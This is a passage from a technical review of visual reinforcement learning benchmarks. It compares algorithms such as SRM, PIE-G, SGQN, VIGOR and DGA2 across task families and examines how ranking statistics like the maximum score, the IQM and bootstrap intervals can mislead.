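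DrQ, DrQ-v2 and CURL scored oddly high on the new robot arms. DrQ-v2 had an average return of 76 with a different arm, but only 48 with the original arm and a new background. DrQ and CURL show the same pattern. If both averages cover the same tasks, changing the background hurt these agents more than changing the arm. The arm test alone would have made them look only a little weaker than the robust methods.

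### Which explanations the experiments support

Yuan and colleagues explain most of these results with conjectures, since they ran no experiment that isolates a proposed cause. Several of these conjectures can be partly checked against scores from the other task families.

RL-ViGen attributes SGQN's trouble in driving and navigation to the first-person view. SGQN focuses on the most influential pixels, which should work best when the agent's own body is in the middle of the picture. A driver's view shows many other objects and no body. This explanation is plausible, since SGQN did well with robot arms and hands. But SGQN's training score in driving was already only about half that of most other methods, and at the easy level it lost 27% of that score, less than PIE-G lost. Much of its weakness in driving may therefore come from failing to learn the task during training. Filming the car from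 behind, which the simulator allows, would show whether the viewpoint is responsible.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that image frequency explains SRM's results. Changes in rain and light alter the balance between an image's low and high frequencies (broad shading and fine detail), and SRM trains on images with some frequencies removed. They also suggest that PIE-G performs worse at night because the photographs used to train its encoder contain mainly high-frequency features. SRM's lead in low light fits this account, but SVEA's scores at the easier levels do not obviously require a frequency explanation, and PIE-G did no worse than SVEA in low light. A better test would keep the learning rule fixed, change only how the training images are altered, and measure the frequencies in the test images.

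RL-ViGen gives a related explanation for the robot arms, attributing SRM's collapse under video backgrounds to its "static" alterations. SVEA also lost nearly half its score in the same step, so the problem was not specific to removing frequencies. In the hand tests, SRM scored 37% with strongly changed colours and 34% with strong video changes, which suggests that moving backgrounds do not always cause a large drop in its score.

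PIE-G's success with the robot hand supposedly comes from fine detail that its encoder learned from photographs. Running VRL3 with its unused first stage, which also trains on ImageNet, would have helped check this by showing how much photographs help without the rest of PIE-G. SGQN is said to resist camera changes because saliency maps make the agent more aware of the shapes and relative positions of objects. Checking this would similarly require comparing SGQN with and without its saliency losses.

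DrQ's modest but steady driving scores have a different proposed cause, called entropy collapse. The entropy of a policy measures how random its choice is for a given image. For a finite set of actions it is

H(π(·|o)) = −Σ_a π(a|o) log π(a|o)

Soft actor-critic, on which DrQ is based, rewards the agent for keeping its policy's entropy high. Yuan and colleagues cite the DrQ-v2 paper's observation that the entropy can still collapse. They infer that DrQ's policy gives the same distribution of actions whatever the image. Visual changes would not affect such an agent, just as a purple background does not affect the platform-game player that always presses right and jump.

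The inference has a gap, because a policy can have low entropy for each image and still choose different actions for different images. A driver might turn left with probability 0.99 at a left-hand bend and right with probability 0.99 at a right-hand one. The entropy is about 0.06 at each bend, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss, but the driver is responding to the road. DrQ's scores also fell from about 38 in training to 22 at the medium level. If the weather affected only the picture, a policy that ignored the picture would have the same expected return in every condition. Either DrQ still responded to the images to some extent, the weather affected the driving itself, or the difference is noise. Yuan and colleagues could have settled whether DrQ ignored the images by comparing its action probabilities across them.

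RL-ViGen also suggests that strong augmentation disturbs training in locomotion and arm tasks because the agent occupies the centre of the picture, whereas first-person views tolerate the extra noise better. The training scores in locomotion fit this explanation, but in the arm tasks SRM reached about 460, level with DrQ-v2 and CURL.

Yuan and colleagues report that strongly augmented methods learned the hand tasks about as well as the other methods, and they credit VRL3's safeguard. This is true of PIE-G and SGQN, which scored about 86% and 89% in training, but SRM reached only about 67% and SVEA 51%. SVEA's poor test scores with the robot hand are therefore partly due to weaker learning in training. At the easier colour level, it kept a larger share of its training score than PIE-G or SGQN did.

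### Task family or kind of change

SGQN's advantage under camera changes has been shown only on the hand tasks. It might disappear in driving, where no part of the agent is in view.

Even the appearance and lighting tests, which every family has, change different things in different families. The hardest driving tests are dark, the hardest locomotion tests camouflage the robot, and the hardest arm tests play a video. SRM's lead in driving may therefore come from the darkness rather than the driving task itself. Testing the algorithms on dimly lit arm tasks would help to separate these two explanations.

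Differences between families are also hard to separate from differences between single tasks, because driving and navigation have one task each. *Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning with Segment Anything Model* (2023), which proposes a method built on an existing image-segmentation model, reports separate scores for the three hand tasks. At the easier video level, PIE-G beat SGQN by 82% to 58% on the door task and by 76% to 69% on the pen task. SGQN led by 61% to 50% on the hammer task, although PIE-G's score there has a reported spread of 21 points. The order of two algorithms may therefore depend on the task even within a family, and an average over the three tasks does not describe hand manipulation in general.

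The conflicting descriptions of the weather in the road-layout tests matter more for DrQ-v2 and CURL than for SVEA and SRM. One description is heavy rain at sunset, which also makes up half of the medium weather level. DrQ-v2 and CURL averaged below 10 at that level on familiar roads, so if the layout tests had the same weather, their near-zero scores on new roads may be due as much to the rain as to the layout. SVEA and SRM averaged above 60 at the medium level, so the new roads probably caused most of their loss, whichever description is correct.

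Tuning also adds some uncertainty. Yuan and colleagues started from the settings in the original papers and ran a small search to improve certain algorithms. In driving, DrQ's learning rate was 0.0005, ten times that of PIE-G. SGQN's settings varied between families and even between hand tasks, where the weight on one of its losses was 0.5 for the door and 0.9 for the hammer and pen. Such tuning is reasonable when an algorithm would otherwise fail to learn, but the resulting scores reflect both the algorithm and its tuning. They do not measure how well one fixed configuration would transfer to a new family.

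A more systematic difference is the size of the encoder's output, which was 50 numbers for DrQ, DrQ-v2 and CURL, and 256 for the other algorithms. The three methods with the smaller output were also the three that did worst in most appearance tests. Size is unlikely to be the main reason, since VRL3 had 256 numbers and still scored zero with new colours. Running DrQ-v2 with the larger output would have removed the doubt.

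### What "no single algorithm" establishes

The conclusion that no algorithm was best everywhere is sound for these eight as Yuan and colleagues configured them, because each was clearly outperformed in at least one test. PIE-G scored 16% against SGQN's 51% under large camera changes, SGQN scored 6 against SRM's 45 in low light, and SRM scored 64 against PIE-G's 142 with robot arms and video. SVEA fell behind in both the camera and the arm tests, and the other four failed almost completely in at least one appearance test.

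Rankings from one task family can be useful in another. Across the tests of appearance and light in locomotion, driving and arm manipulation, each of the four robust methods can be compared with each of DrQ, DrQ-v2 and CURL at every level. The robust method scored higher in 92 of these 96 comparisons. All four exceptions were in driving, and three involved DrQ. An engineer choosing a method for a robot arm would have been right to prefer a robust method to DrQ-v2 based on the locomotion tests, but those tests would have been a poor guide to which robust method to choose.

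Wibowo and colleagues also conclude that no method was best under every change. For visual changes, they reanalysed the RL-ViGen scores rather than repeating the runs, so their conclusion does not make the original runs more reliable. They count a fixed background as part of the starting state and a moving light as part of the dynamics, whereas the formal account used here assigns both to the renderer.

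The 2023 scores do not rule out that a combination of existing methods, or a later algorithm, could lead in all five families. Yuan and colleagues suggest that combining methods could help, for example by adding SRM's frequency-based alterations to PIE-G's pre-trained encoder, but they did not test that combination.

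## Whether newer algorithms lead on every task

The algorithms in the RL-ViGen comparison date from 2022 or earlier, so the finding that none was best everywhere could be out of date. Yuan and colleagues also concluded that no existing algorithm could handle all the tasks and kinds of change well. A new method that ranked first on every task would not necessarily refute this, because it could beat its rivals on a task and still perform badly.

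VIGOR is the strongest challenge so far to the claim about rankings. Park and colleagues report that it had a higher mean score than eight other methods on each of ten tasks.

### VIGOR against eight baselines

The researchers used six tasks from DeepMind Control and four from Robosuite, with ten random seeds. All the agents trained in the ordinary scenes for a million gradient steps and were then tested zero-shot under a protocol based on RL-ViGen's. Five of the baselines are the familiar DrQ-v2, SVEA, SRM, Dr. G and TD-MPC2, the algorithm VIGOR builds on. DreamerV3 is a model-based method that learns to reconstruct its images and trains its actor on imagined sequences. HRSSM is a variant of DreamerV3 without the reconstruction. SimGRL is a model-free method that overlays photographs on all its training images.

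VIGOR averaged 777.6 in DeepMind Control, 3.4% more than SRM, which came second with 752.0. In Robosuite it averaged 131.8, which was 43.6% more than SRM's 91.8, but its lead was only 16.2% by the interquartile mean. The table gives mean returns over all the visual changes and difficulty levels. Its last column shows results for a second version of VIGOR, which Park and colleagues built on DreamerV3 instead of TD-MPC2.

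| Task | Best of the eight baselines | VIGOR | VIGOR on DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walks | 795.5 (DreamerV3) | 811.3 | 927.7 |
| Finger spins an object | 801.5 (SRM) | 809.1 | 458.3 |
| Cheetah runs | 443.7 (SRM) | 461.6 | 490.9 |
| Walker stands | 933.5 (SVEA) | 938.6 | 979.7 |
| Arm reaches a target | 875.5 (SimGRL) | 899.0 | 925.2 |
| Cart swings up a pole | 745.7 (SRM) | 746.0 | 825.2 |
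| Robot arm opens a door | 92.5 (SRM) | 143.9 | 175.2 |
| Robot arm lifts a cube | 27.0 (DrQ-v2) | 35.4 | 12.6 |
| Robot arm puts a nut on a peg | 11.8 (SVEA) | 15.5 | 12.6 |
| Robot arms fit a peg in a hole | 239.1 (SRM) | 332.6 | 192.0 |

On three of the DeepMind Control tasks, VIGOR leads by less than 8 points out of 1,000, and on the cart-pole task it leads by only 0.3. VIGOR's cart-pole scores have a standard deviation of 174 across runs and visual changes, so SRM could easily come first if the experiment were repeated. VIGOR's leads on Robosuite are much larger in relative terms, from 31% to 56%, although its lead on the nut task is less than four points.

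The DreamerV3 version of VIGOR scored higher than the standard version on six of the ten tasks, so standard VIGOR ranks first on every task only if the DreamerV3 version is excluded. But the DreamerV3 version scored below seven of the eight baselines on the spinning task. Its mean there was 458 with a standard deviation of 441, roughly what would result if half the scores were near 900 and the other half near zero. Park and colleagues suspect that success on this task depends on the random seed.

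### Where VIGOR's lead ends

A method can have a high mean score over seven kinds of visual change and still be beaten on one of them. VIGOR was first or close to first on six, but SimGRL had the highest score when a video replaced the whole background. SimGRL did poorly on several tasks, however. It averaged 206 on the running task, less than half of SRM's score, and came second to last with the robot arms. The choice of method therefore depends on whether an engineer expects moving backgrounds or wants good results across tasks.

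No agent kept reliable control when the camera rotated. Park and colleagues allowed the camera angles to change by up to 27° at the easy level and 72° at the hard level, either once per episode or continuously. In some cart-pole episodes the body left the picture, so even a perfect encoder would have had no image of it to encode. None of the agents had trained on rotated images, and the comparison left out SADA, which can train on them. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a method designed for rotation could do.

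PIE-G and SGQN are more serious omissions. In the RL-ViGen comparison, they tied for first place on the hardest robot-arm level, with more than twice the score of SRM. Park and colleagues required most of their baselines to have official code, reproducible scores and an explicit aim of visual robustness, but they don't say which criterion ruled out PIE-G or SGQN. The 43.6% lead in Robosuite is over SRM, which may not have been the strongest algorithm available.

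Park and colleagues also ran the baselines themselves. This is normal and puts every method through the same test, but the results then depend partly on the settings used. For example, the encoders of SVEA and SRM output 50 numbers in these experiments and those of TD-MPC2 and VIGOR output 512, following each method's usual configuration. Yuan and colleagues gave SVEA and SRM 256.

Some of the Robosuite baselines barely learned the tasks in training. Park and colleagues counted the episodes that each method needed to reach a quarter of TD-MPC2's final training return, and recorded 2,000 if it never did. VIGOR needed 655 on average and SRM 1,240. SimGRL's average was 1,985 and HRSSM's was 2,000, which means that HRSSM never reached the threshold. TD-MPC2 and SimGRL did about equally badly in the zero-shot tests, averaging 40.2 and 40.3, but for different reasons. TD-MPC2 had learned quickly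 but failed to generalise, while SimGRL had learned very little.

In DeepMind Control, VIGOR had the best zero-shot score after just 100,000 gradient steps, a tenth of the usual number, so its lead there does not depend on long training. TD-MPC2 had the best training score at that point but ranked in the middle on zero-shot score.

These results do not refute Yuan and colleagues' claim that no algorithm handles everything well. On the door and peg tasks together, VIGOR's average return was 332 at the easy level, 237 at the hard level and 146 at the extreme level. It outperformed its rivals but lost more than half of its score as the images became less familiar.

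### How well one task predicts another

Five of the eight baselines outperformed the other seven on at least one task: SRM on five, SVEA on two, and DreamerV3, SimGRL and DrQ-v2 on one each. Any of these five could therefore have ranked first on a single-task benchmark, depending on the task chosen.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same n methods. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks, then

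ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is +1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the result for two tasks and for the two family averages.

| Method | Walker walks | Finger spins | d² | Average, DeepMind Control | Average, Robosuite | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1 | 8 | 49 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
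| HRSSM | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Dr. G | 3 | 7 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| SVEA | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DrQ-v2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| SRM | 6 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SimGRL | 7 | 2 | 25 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| TD-MPC2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 124 | | | 30 |

With n = 8, the denominator is 8 × 63 = 504. For the two tasks, ρ = 1 − 744/504 = −0.48. For the two family averages, ρ = 1 − 180/504 = +0.64.

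The walking and spinning tasks come from the same simulator and have the same visual changes, but their rankings are partly reversed. DreamerV3 is first on one and last on the other. A researcher who had tested only the walker would have placed SRM, the best baseline in both families on average, sixth out of eight. Ranks exaggerate the differences in this case, since SVEA, DrQ-v2 and SRM are within nine points of one another on the walking task. But DreamerV3's score also differs greatly between the two tasks, falling from 795 to 268.

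This pair has the lowest correlation of the 15 possible pairs of DeepMind Control tasks. The highest is +0.79, between reaching a target and swinging up the pole, and the average is about +0.30. How algorithms rank on one task usually gives some indication of how they rank on another, but not a reliable one.

Ranking the baselines by their average over all six DeepMind Control tasks gives a correlation of +0.64 with the Robosuite average, higher than four of the six tasks give individually. The single-task correlations range from +0.21 (spinning or reaching) to +0.86 (running). The running task was a better guide than the six-task average, but nobody could have known that without the Robosuite results.

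With only eight methods, a random shuffle would produce a correlation of +0.64 or more about once in 20 attempts. Much of the agreement also comes from the two leaders, SRM and SVEA. Among the other six, the correlation between the family averages is only +0.14. Three of those six scored between 40 and 41 in Robosuite, so their order there is close to arbitrary. An engineer with a robot arm could have used the DeepMind Control average to find the two best baselines, but it would have been nearly useless for choosing among the rest.

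### A design choice that reverses between families

The same problem affects design choices within an algorithm. In VIGOR, half the training images get a strong alteration (an overlaid photograph) on top of the weak one (a small shift). To test whether this split matters, Park and colleagues tried other mixtures on two tasks from DeepMind Control (reaching and cart-pole) and two from Robosuite (the door and the peg). The percentages, which they round down, are shares of standard VIGOR's score.

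| Alteration of the training images | Return, DeepMind Control | Share of VIGOR | Return, Robosuite | Share of VIGOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak only | 690 | 83% | 113 | 47% |
| Strong only | 399 | 48% | 149 | 62% |
| Weak and strong on every image | 516 | 62% | 189 | 79% |
| Strong on one image in five | 795 | 96% | 179 | 75% |
| Strong on one image in three | 778 | 94% | 192 | 80% |
| Strong on two images in three | 732 | 88% | 209 | 87% |
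| Strong on half the images (VIGOR) | 823 | 100% | 238 | 100% |

Weak alterations alone work much better than strong ones alone in DeepMind Control, but worse in Robosuite. Someone who had tuned the method on DeepMind Control without trying an even split would have chosen to overlay one image in five, the worst of the four mixtures on Robosuite's robot-arm tasks.

Park and colleagues explain that overlaying every image makes it hard for the agent to learn an accurate model, while small shifts alone don't prepare it for the more severe changes in Robosuite. The spread of scores supports the first claim. With strong alterations only, returns in DeepMind Control had a standard deviation of 412 around a mean of 399, so some runs probably learned very little. Given this variation and only two tasks per family, the reversal between weak and strong alterations is credible, but the exact ranking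 of the mixtures is not. In DeepMind Control, the score falls from 823 to 778 and then rises to 795 as the share of overlaid images shrinks, which looks like noise.

The importance of VIGOR's losses also depends on the task family. Without the dynamics consistency loss, the agent kept 89% of its score in DeepMind Control but only 46% in Robosuite, where the tasks use robot arms. Without encoder stabilisation, it kept 93% in DeepMind Control and 88% in Robosuite. An experiment in DeepMind Control alone would have made the two losses seem similarly minor.

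Another test only partly supports Park and colleagues' claim that VIGOR's robustness does not depend on which strong alteration is used. When they replaced the overlay with random convolution, VIGOR still performed well with new colours but did much worse with video backgrounds.

### Other recent winners

Lee and Hwang (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adaptive Augmentation for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method called DGA2 on DeepMind Control, the Adroit robot hand and Procgen. DGA2 replaces the less important parts of each training image with scenery from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from random noise. A saliency map S from the critic decides which parts to keep:

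aug(o) = S ⊙ o + (1 − S) ⊙ d

Here d is the generated picture. The method changes the scenery only when the agent is improving. If R_e is the return of the latest episode, R_{e−1} the one before and R_max the best so far, it mixes the current noise x with fresh noise z:

x_new = (x + vz) / √(v² + 1), with v = 12 (R_e − R_{e−1}) / (R_max − R_{e−1})

If the best return is 800 and the agent improves from 500 to 525, then v = 12 × 25/300 = 1, and the next noise is an equal mix of the old noise and fresh noise. If the agent gets worse, the scenery doesn't change. If it matches or beats its best return, the method starts again from fresh noise.

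Lee and Hwang added DGA2 to three algorithms (soft actor-critic, DrQ and SVEA) and ran them on five DeepMind Control tasks with easy and hard versions of the colour and video tests. DGA2 had the highest average return in all 12 combinations of algorithm and test, but some of these wins are negligible. With DrQ on hard colours, it scored 866 and random overlay scored 865, and *Supplementary Material for “Diffusion Guided Adaptive Augmentation”* (2025) reports a better average rank for overlay over the five tasks. With SVEA, DGA2 came first on all five tasks in both video tests but on only two in each colour test.

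Its advantage largely disappeared with the robot hand, where Lee and Hwang built DGA2 on top of PIE-G. The table shows success rates over three random seeds.

| Test | SVEA | SGQN | PIE-G | PIE-G with DGA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, easy colours | 49% | 34% | 85% | 88% |
| Door, hard colours | 15% | 14% | 56% | 61% |
| Door, easy video | 51% | 33% | 85% | 82% |
| Door, hard video | 10% | 7% | 41% | 53% |
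| Hammer, easy colours | 36% | 65% | 56% | 62% |
| Hammer, hard colours | 17% | 25% | 49% | 36% |
| Hammer, easy video | 11% | 54% | 57% | 64% |
| Hammer, hard video | 6% | 18% | 46% | 22% |

DGA2 came first in four of the eight tests, PIE-G in three and SGQN in one. Lee and Hwang write that DGA2 had the highest success rate in all the door tests, but in their figures PIE-G had the highest rate in the easy video test. In the hard hammer tests, adding DGA2 made PIE-G clearly worse and halved its success rate in the one with video. Over all eight tests, PIE-G averaged 59% both with and without DGA2. In Procgen, DGA2 combined with the algorithm DrAC had the best average rank but came first in only four of the eight games.

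The winning methods in different papers are hard to compare because most researchers test their own method against older ones, and several of the winners have never been tested against each other. Park and colleagues cite DGA2 but did not run it. Zhou, Wu and Tan report in *PQDA* (2026) that their method, which alters the foreground and background of each image differently, outperforms the state of the art in DeepMind Control and robotic manipulation, but VIGOR's baselines don't include that method either. Lee and Hwang tested another of their methods, from *Fourier Guided Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on DeepMind Control and Procgen, but only DeepMind Control belongs to a family in RL-ViGen.

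The papers also give different impressions of older methods such as SRM. In Park and colleagues' tests, SRM was the best baseline, ahead of SimGRL, which trains on overlaid photographs. In Lee and Hwang's tests, SRM scored lower than random overlay in all 12 DeepMind Control averages. The experiments differ in too many ways for these results to be called contradictory. Lee and Hwang applied SRM's alteration to other base algorithms, trained for 500,000 environment steps and used video in half of their tests, while Park and colleagues used video in one of seven kinds of change.

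Random convolution had more consistent effects across algorithms. With soft actor-critic, Lee and Hwang found that it scored 852 on hard colours, against 834 for DGA2, but only 238 on hard video, against 616. They attribute its success to the similarity between the colours it produces and those in the test. The version of VIGOR with random convolution had the same strength and weakness, although its base algorithm is very different. In both cases, the kind of alteration predicted where the agent would do well.

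Park and colleagues did not test VIGOR on the driving, navigation or robot-hand families of RL-ViGen. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes driving agents that trained in one simulated CARLA town and were tested in four others. The average success rate was 14.3% for ChatScene-PPO, 6.8% for VLM-RL and 5.8% for the new method, DriveVLM-RL. DriveVLM-RL had the lowest collision speed in every unseen town, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two, though a car that drives very slowly would also collide at low speed. Which method leads depends on whether completing the route or limiting damage matters more. The new towns also have different roads, so the test was not purely visual.

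## How scores are turned into a ranking of algorithms

Park and colleagues report a 43.6% lead for VIGOR in Robosuite. That figure is based on 40 training runs per method and depends on which agents they tested, which scores they kept and how they combined them. Other reasonable choices would have shrunk the lead and changed the order of the weaker methods.

### Training score, test score and gap

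Cherepanov and colleagues warn that a small gap between training and test scores can hide failure in both conditions. A low test score is also ambiguous, because the agent may have lost its skill when the visuals changed or may never have learned the task.

Two pairs from their platform game show the difference. When the agent's figure changed from a teal circle to a pink one, success fell from 0.99 to 0.85, a loss of 14%. When it changed from a skeleton to a clown, success fell from 0.60 to 0.55, a loss of 8%. The change to a clown looks milder by the gap but more harmful by the test score. The training score with the skeleton has a standard error of 0.16, which is what six perfect runs and four complete failures would give, so the low test score with the clown is probably due mostly to agents that never learned the game.

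An average like this mixes how often training works with how well a trained agent copes with new images. Someone who can train ten agents and discard the failures cares mainly about how well the good ones cope. CURL, DrQ and SVEA never learned this game, so their success rates were already almost zero and could barely fall. A ranking by gap in percentage points would therefore put all three ahead of PPO.

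If all the scores come from the same policies, any two of the three numbers determine the third. Papers often use scores from different policies, for example by taking the training and test scores from different points in a run, so it is safer to report all three.

### Choosing which agent to test

A training run produces a long series of policies, and researchers have to decide which to score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) describe averaging the scores from the final training episodes as a typical and relatively safe choice. Cherepanov and colleagues instead record the best value each run reached, and call the result an "upper envelope" on what a method can achieve.

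The highest success rate measured during training tends to overestimate a policy's true success rate, even if the policy never changes. Suppose a policy succeeds in exactly half of all episodes, and researchers test it 20 times during training, with 128 episodes per test, the number used in KAGE-Bench. Each measured success rate has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 128) = 0.044. The highest of 20 measurements is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the recorded success rate would be around 58%. Real policies also improve and worsen during training, which raises the maximum further, so of two algorithms with the same average performance, the more erratic one will rank higher.

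Agarwal and colleagues found a case in which this reversed a published ranking. The Atari 100k benchmark has 26 video games, and the agent may play each for only two to three hours. CURL's published scores came from a protocol that involved taking a maximum. DER, a data-efficient version of an older algorithm called Rainbow, had lower published scores. When they scored DER with CURL's protocol, it scored far above CURL's published results, and their own runs strongly favoured DER.

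KAGE-Bench uses the maximum for both plain PPO and PPO with colour cutout, so the comparison between them is fairer, although both sets of scores are still too high.

### Tuning on the test

Settings can leak information in the same way. Suppose a developer trains an agent with five different weights on a loss, tests all five with video backgrounds and publishes the best score. That score is the highest of five noisy measurements, and the chosen weight may suit those particular videos. To avoid this, the developer could choose the weight using the training images or a further set of visual changes that appears in neither training nor the final test.

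A whole field can also tune its models to a test over many papers. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reviews theory on how far this can go. In the worst case, someone who has seen the scores of i earlier models on a test set of N examples can inflate the next score by an amount that grows like √(i/N). Studies of popular image-classification tests and Kaggle competitions found much less overfitting than this worst case.

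Those studies offer limited reassurance about visual reinforcement learning, where the tests contain few distinct images. Each robot-arm level in RL-ViGen has ten scenes. If the scene is the relevant unit, N is 10, and the worst-case bound gives no guarantee against overfitting after about ten attempts. Running more episodes in the same ten scenes makes the measurement more precise but doesn't make overfitting to those scenes any harder.

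A method's rank can depend on how its settings were chosen. VIGOR trains on an even split of weakly and strongly altered images. Park and colleagues compared this split with others under the test conditions, on four of the ten tasks in their main comparison. If they chose the even split because it came first there, rather than fixing it beforehand, VIGOR had an advantage over baselines that ran with their usual settings.

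On the two Robosuite tasks in this experiment, the door and the peg, the choice of split hardly affects which algorithm ranks first. SRM averages 166 on them, and VIGOR scored at least 179 with every split. On the two DeepMind Control tasks, VIGOR beats SRM only with the even split. SRM averages 802 there, while VIGOR scored 823 with the even split and between 732 and 795 with the others.

A related problem arises when training images resemble the test images. VIGOR blends photographs from Places, a large collection of pictures of scenes, into its training images, and some of the tests put natural video behind the agent. The test is still zero-shot because the pictures are different, but the designers may have chosen photographs over random colours or stripes because of what they expected to find in the test. The published scores don't show whether they made this choice before or after seeing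 the video scores. If they made it afterwards, they tuned on the test; otherwise, they made an assumption about the world that a user can accept or reject.

The resemblance probably helps on the video tests. On the hardest one, SimGRL, which also trains on overlaid photographs, had a normalised score of about 0.79, while TD-MPC2, which doesn't, scored about 0.05. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the overlays may not explain the whole gap. The resemblance also cannot explain VIGOR's overall lead in DeepMind Control, because VIGOR was at or near the top on the other six kinds of change, including moved lights and cameras, which look nothing like a blended photograph.

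### One task with most of the points

The next step is to combine the scores from several tasks. The table shows mean returns in Robosuite from Park and colleagues, followed by three summaries of them. The last column gives the average across the four tasks after each task's nine means are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

| Method | Door | Cube | Nut | Peg | Mean | IQM | Mean after rescaling |
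|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 143.9 | 35.4 | 15.5 | 332.6 | 131.8 | 58.7 | 1.00 |
| SRM | 92.5 | 25.5 | 10.2 | 239.1 | 91.8 | 50.5 | 0.63 |
| SVEA | 76.1 | 20.6 | 11.8 | 222.6 | 82.8 | 38.7 | 0.58 |
| DreamerV3 | 35.0 | 23.7 | 3.4 | 195.2 | 64.3 | 30.1 | 0.35 |
| Dr. G | 13.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 200.8 | 54.0 | 3.6 | 0.11 |
| HRSSM | 6.8 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 166.9 | 45.1 | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| DrQ-v2 | 7.6 | 27.0 | 0.6 | 128.8 | 41.0 | 15.7 | 0.20 |
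| SimGRL | 1.0 | 21.6 | 1.3 | 137.3 | 40.3 | 7.2 | 0.17 |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 157.4 | 40.2 | 1.7 | 0.04 |

The peg task largely determines the mean of the raw returns. It supplies 332.6 of the 527.4 points in the sum of VIGOR's four means, or 63%, and 98% of the sum for TD-MPC2. Even SimGRL, which learned very little in Robosuite, scored 137 points on this task, so an agent can apparently earn well over 100 points there without much skill.

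The interquartile mean, or IQM, is meant to limit the influence of extreme scores. Researchers pool the scores from all runs and tasks, sort them, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. For n sorted scores x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎, with n divisible by four,

IQM = (2/n) Σ_{i=n/4+1}^{3n/4} x₍ᵢ₎

The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of the scores. For the invented scores 0, 0, 3, 4, 6, 11, 20 and 156, the mean is 25 and the IQM is (3 + 4 + 6 + 11)/4 = 6. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM because a few exceptional tasks can dominate the mean, while the median stays the same even if nearly half of the tasks score zero. The median also needs many more runs than the IQM to give a stable estimate.

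Dr. G has a higher mean score than DrQ-v2 (54.0 against 41.0) but a lower interquartile mean, or IQM (3.6 against 15.7). Dr. G leads by 72 points on the peg task, trails by 26 on the cube, and scores about the same as DrQ-v2 on the door and the nut. The peg task supplies a quarter of all the scores, and for these two methods they are mostly the highest ones. The IQM drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores, so it discards nearly all the peg results. The remaining scores come mainly from the other three tasks, where DrQ-v2 can lift the cube and Dr. G can do almost nothing.

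Here the IQM removes a whole task, which is different from ignoring a few lucky runs. This happens because Park and colleagues calculated it from raw returns. Agarwal and colleagues first put every task on a common scale,

x = (raw score − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

In Atari games, the low reference score is usually that of a random player and the high one that of an average human. Robosuite has no human score, so the rescaled column in the table uses the scores of the worst and best of the nine methods instead. This is a makeshift solution, because adding or removing a method can change the scale. But it gives each task the same range without discarding any tasks, and it ranks the methods in exactly the same order as the IQM.

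The top four methods are the same in all three summaries. The order of the next four varies, with DrQ-v2 moving from seventh to fifth and Dr. G from fifth to eighth. VIGOR's lead over SRM is much smaller with the IQM than with the mean, partly because the peg task accounts for 58% of its lead in the mean. An engineer who wants a robot to fit pegs needs the scores in the peg column rather than any of these averages.

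Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of well-known algorithms on 55 Atari games changed with the choice of summary statistic. They also found that many Procgen papers divide each score by PPO's score on the same game, which makes the mean depend heavily on a few games.

### What the confidence intervals cover

Training the same algorithm with different random seeds gives different scores. To measure this effect, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k and sampled small groups of those runs. The medians that papers had reported from a handful of runs were often far from the values the algorithms would reach on average. One published ranking placed DER below a method called OTR, but DER may be the better of the two.

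They recommend reporting an interval from a stratified bootstrap. Suppose there are four tasks with ten runs each. A program randomly draws ten runs from the first task's ten, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the other three tasks, then calculates the mean or IQM of the 40 scores. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In tests on Atari 100k, these intervals were reliable with ten runs per task but too narrow with three. Lee and Hwang's robot-hand results for DGA2 are based on only three runs.

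The guide *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also favours the bootstrap as a default, but adds that the bootstrap generally needs more data than other methods to give a tight interval.

Park and colleagues report bootstrap intervals for the mean score in Robosuite of 124.9 to 138.8 for VIGOR and 87.2 to 96.6 for SRM. The intervals for the IQM overlap, at 50.8 to 67.2 for VIGOR and 45.5 to 55.6 for SRM. This overlap does not show that the two methods are equally good. Agarwal and colleagues point out that settling the question would require an interval for the difference between them.

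The intervals for the mean look too narrow for 40 runs. VIGOR's scores on the four tasks have standard deviations of 202, 75, 39 and 114, or about 123 when pooled. With n independent scores, the interval would extend 1.96 × 123/√n on either side of the mean. The published interval extends about 7, so n would be roughly 1,200, the number of scores from four tasks, three difficulty levels, ten scenes and ten seeds. The DeepMind Control intervals fit the same pattern, with about 8,400 scores from 60 runs.

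If this reading is right, the bootstrap treated 30 scores from one trained agent as 30 independent samples. They are not independent, because an agent that never learned to open the door will fail in all 30 scenes. At the extreme, if each agent scored the same in every scene, the correct interval would be √30, or about 5.5, times as wide. VIGOR's mean would then be uncertain by about 38 points either way and SRM's by about 26, so the intervals would overlap. The correct width is somewhere between the reported width and this extreme, and could be estimated by resampling whole agents, with their 30 scores kept together. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues count each run once, with its score averaged over 100 test episodes.

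A better measure for some purposes is the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task:

P(X > Y) = (1/M) Σ_m P(X_m > Y_m)

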